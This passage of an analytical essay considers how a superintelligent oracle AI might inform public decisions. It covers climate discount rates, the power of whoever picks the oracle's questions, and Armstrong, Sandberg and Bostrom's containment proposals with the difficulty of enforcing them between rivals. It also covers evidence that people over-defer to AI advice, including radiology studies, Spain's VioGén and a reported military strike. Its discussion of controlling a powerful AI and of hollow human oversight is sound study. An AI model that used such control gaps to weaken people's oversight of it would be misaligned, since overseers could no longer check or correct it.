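Nordhaus tried to avoid these questions by taking his rate from financial markets. If investments return 5.5% a year, $5 billion invested today will grow to more than $1 trillion in a century, so spending $100 billion to prevent the damage looks foolish. This argument depends partly on facts that an oracle could supply, such as future returns. It also assumes that people will leave the money invested for 100 years and then give it to whoever suffers the damage, which no existing investment guarantees.

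The choice has large practical effects. American agencies have judged new regulations using an estimate of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. According to the Cato Institute, the figure was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. Much of the variation came from changes in the discount rate. In 2025, Trump told agencies to stop considering the figure.

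### Can an oracle show people what their values imply?

An oracle might still help by showing people what their own values imply. For example, it could tell a voter who thinks a pure time preference of 1.5% a year is modest that this rate counts the wellbeing of someone living 50 years from now about half as much as hers, and that of someone living 300 years from now about 1% as much. If she finds this unacceptable, she can choose a lower rate. But a rate of zero has awkward consequences too, since under some assumptions it requires each generation to give up almost everything for the ones that follow.

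Which policy follows from a moral principle sometimes depends on a forecast. The economist Partha Dasgupta criticised Stern for showing too little concern for the poor and suggested an η of 2 to 4. Ackerman explains that these values mean spending less on the climate if future people will be richer, because people today are then the poor ones. If warming makes future people poorer, the same values mean spending more. A voter who shared Dasgupta's concern would need a good forecast to know which policy to support.

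People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. A survey reported in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* found strong support among philosophers for a 2% discount rate, which most economists also backed. An oracle could look for other policies that people with different values would accept.

The objection is that learning what your values imply doesn't tell you whether they are right. Broome says that moral arguments are rarely conclusive, partly because everyone has conflicting intuitions. If an oracle proves that two of the voter's convictions conflict, she still has to decide which to give up. The order in which it presents the examples could also influence her.

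An oracle that inferred people's values from their behaviour could also mistake impatience for a value. Someone who saves too little for retirement is probably impatient, and doesn't believe that her wellbeing will matter less when she is 70. Broome (2025) adds in *Philosophy protects the climate* that even if values did come from preferences, it would be wrong to count only the present generation's. An oracle could try to predict what people in 2126 will want, but somebody would still have to decide how much their wishes count, which is the question the discount rate was supposed to answer.

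Not everyone accepts that future people should count equally. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defend a tradition going back to David Hume that allows people to care more about those close to them. They think it probably matches public attitudes around the world. An oracle could test that claim, but the result wouldn't show whether the attitudes are justified.

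Britain recently divided this work between human experts and ministers. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended lowering the growth figure in the government's formula from 2% to 1.5%, in line with official forecasts and the past 50 years of data. They left pure time preference at 0.5%. They considered both 0 and 0.5% plausible, and found little good evidence about what society prefers.

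HM Treasury's terms of reference gave the experts full control of their report but left ministers free to reject its recommendations. In November, the University of York (2026) announced that ministers had accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, so a benefit of £100 million in 30 years counts as £41 million today instead of £36 million.

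### Who chooses the questions?

Whoever chooses the questions has power, even if the oracle is completely honest. A city council's wording of a question about traffic favours some solutions, and therefore some residents, over others. Patients with a rare disease gain nothing from a medical oracle if nobody asks about their disease.

An owner could also ask how to ruin a competitor, rig an election or disable another country's defences. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned about the power an oracle would give the first group to own one. They proposed that the owners publish their questions in advance and ask only those approved by a large supermajority, such as nine-tenths. They also favoured solutions that people could check and reverse.

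The supermajority would block more harmful questions than a simple majority, but also more useful ones. Suppose ten people vote independently on each question, and each has a 50% chance of approving a harmful one. At least six will approve it 38% of the time, but at least nine will do so only 1% of the time. If each member has a 90% chance of approving a useful question, it will get at least nine votes only 74% of the time, though it would almost always get at least six.

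The voters would have to be independent in practice as well. Ten executives of the same company might all approve a question that would make the company richer at everyone else's expense. If the seats went to countries instead, any two could block a question, so two oil exporters might veto a search for a cheap replacement for petrol.

Publishing the questions gives outsiders time to object, but it lets competitors see what the oracle's owner is working on. Some questions are dangerous to publish. If a government asked how an enemy could shut down its power grid, publishing the question would reveal what the government is worried about and might give the enemy an idea.

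Preferring reversible solutions makes sense for a road charge, which a council can abolish. It offers less protection when the solution is knowledge, because nobody can withdraw instructions for making a weapon once people have copied them.

All these rules would be much easier to apply to a single oracle than to several competing ones. Suppose two companies own equally good oracles, and one publishes its questions a month before asking them. The other can immediately ask its own oracle the same questions. Waiting is therefore another collective action problem. The delay would matter less to a company that was a year ahead than to one that was a week ahead.

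Rival states would have the same difficulty and less reason to trust each other. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a question is a few lines of text that someone can type into a hidden copy of the oracle. Inspectors might be able to monitor the large data centres that a superintelligence would need, but to enforce the 2012 rules they would also need to see what people asked there, which a government would be very reluctant to allow.

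The proposals therefore look workable for one laboratory, or for a public body that controls the only oracle. A country could also legally require its companies to follow the proposals for a few dangerous subjects, such as new viruses. Rivals would need an enforceable agreement with inspections and penalties. They would need it even if each oracle were perfectly contained, because every owner could still use honest answers against the others.

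### Does the person who signs really decide?

An oracle formally leaves every decision to people, but a minister who signs whatever it recommends may be deciding very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for real human control. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. The second, "tracing", is that someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is officially responsible for a system but can neither understand nor change it does not meet the second condition.

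Experiments show that people can defer to bad advice even in their own profession. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions attributed to an AI, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In another study the paper cites, bad advice misled people about equally whether they thought it came from a human or an AI.

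AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned them nothing, people with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests they could still think for themselves but were less willing to.

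People don't always defer to AI advice, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

These results probably differ because the tasks differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that how strong and persistent over-reliance is seems to vary with the task, how the system presents its advice and how accountable people are for the result. People would mostly ask a superintelligent oracle questions they find very hard, and the evidence on such questions is less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of help raised their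 accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but made no clear difference where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

Explaining an AI's advice may not stop people from relying on it too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Having people decide before they see the advice works better. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, although people prefer systems that don't require it.

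A ministry could adopt that rule, but its officials may have good personal reasons to defer to the oracle. An official who follows bad advice from the oracle can say that anyone would have done the same, but if she overrules it and patients die, she may lose her job. Holding officials accountable could make them defer more, unless their superiors also examine cases where officials accepted bad advice.

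Since 2007, Spain's police have used VioGén, a statistical program far simpler than an oracle, to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, the program assigns a risk level, and the officers can raise it if they think it is too low. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the program's level in about 95% of cases.

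That doesn't prove officers have stopped thinking, because the program may usually have been right. A better test would count how many of the program's mistakes the officers corrected. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites the researcher Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms is a rubber stamp in practice.

In war, people may have very little time to examine a recommendation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's military system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India,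 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Many people can review targets at the same time, so the rate of strikes alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the school.

### Responsibility, legitimacy and the cost of refusing advice

Some people argue that certain decisions must stay with humans even if a machine would make them well. In an address to a Vatican meeting on AI, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) says that a person on a list of suspects risks being reduced to a piece of data. He warns that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing a faceless entity.

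Pope Leo says that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", as translated in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*. This is a demanding standard because oversight must be "effective" and "informed", so an officer who approves a target without understanding why the system chose it would not meet it. Leo also says that people already know many of the right ethical principles but need institutions to apply them, including international ones with shared standards and independent supervision.

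Responsibility matters partly because it gives people someone to hold to account. If a minister closes a hospital, patients can demand her reasons, take her to court or vote her government out. They can't do any of this to an oracle, and if the minister says "the oracle recommended it", she hasn't answered a patient who thinks the ministry asked it the wrong question.

Democratic legitimacy is another reason to keep people in charge, especially when they disagree about values. Voters who lose an argument over road charges may accept the result if they had a fair chance to influence it. Broome treats expert recommendations as inputs to a democratic decision, which requires debate as well as voting. An oracle could improve the debate without taking over the decision. This argument is weaker for purely factual questions, such as whether a drug is poisonous, because a vote can't change the answer.

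The opposing argument is that refusing a machine's better decisions also harms people. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients with a serious disease and an AI misdiagnoses 5%. For every 10,000 patients, keeping the decision with the doctors causes 500 extra misdiagnoses. Those patients have as much reason to complain as the victims of a faulty machine.

Giving people a veto over the AI can add more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose an oracle makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An official who catches 10 of those errors but also rejects 20 good recommendations has increased the number of mistakes by 10. The veto could still be worth having if the errors she caught were catastrophic and the good recommendations she rejected were minor. Officials could save their attention for decisions where a mistake would be very serious or impossible to reverse.

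Some evidence suggests that machines can make better decisions than people even where a person's freedom is at stake. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used past cases from New York City to compare judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial with those of a computer program. In their simulation, the program could reduce missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

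If those results held in real courts, refusing to use the program would keep thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. But the program can't determine which of the two improvements the city should choose, or how to divide the gain between them. Elected officials could make that choice in public and let the program apply it, with a judge to hear appeals. The officials would then be responsible for the policy, even though a person wouldn't make every decision under it.
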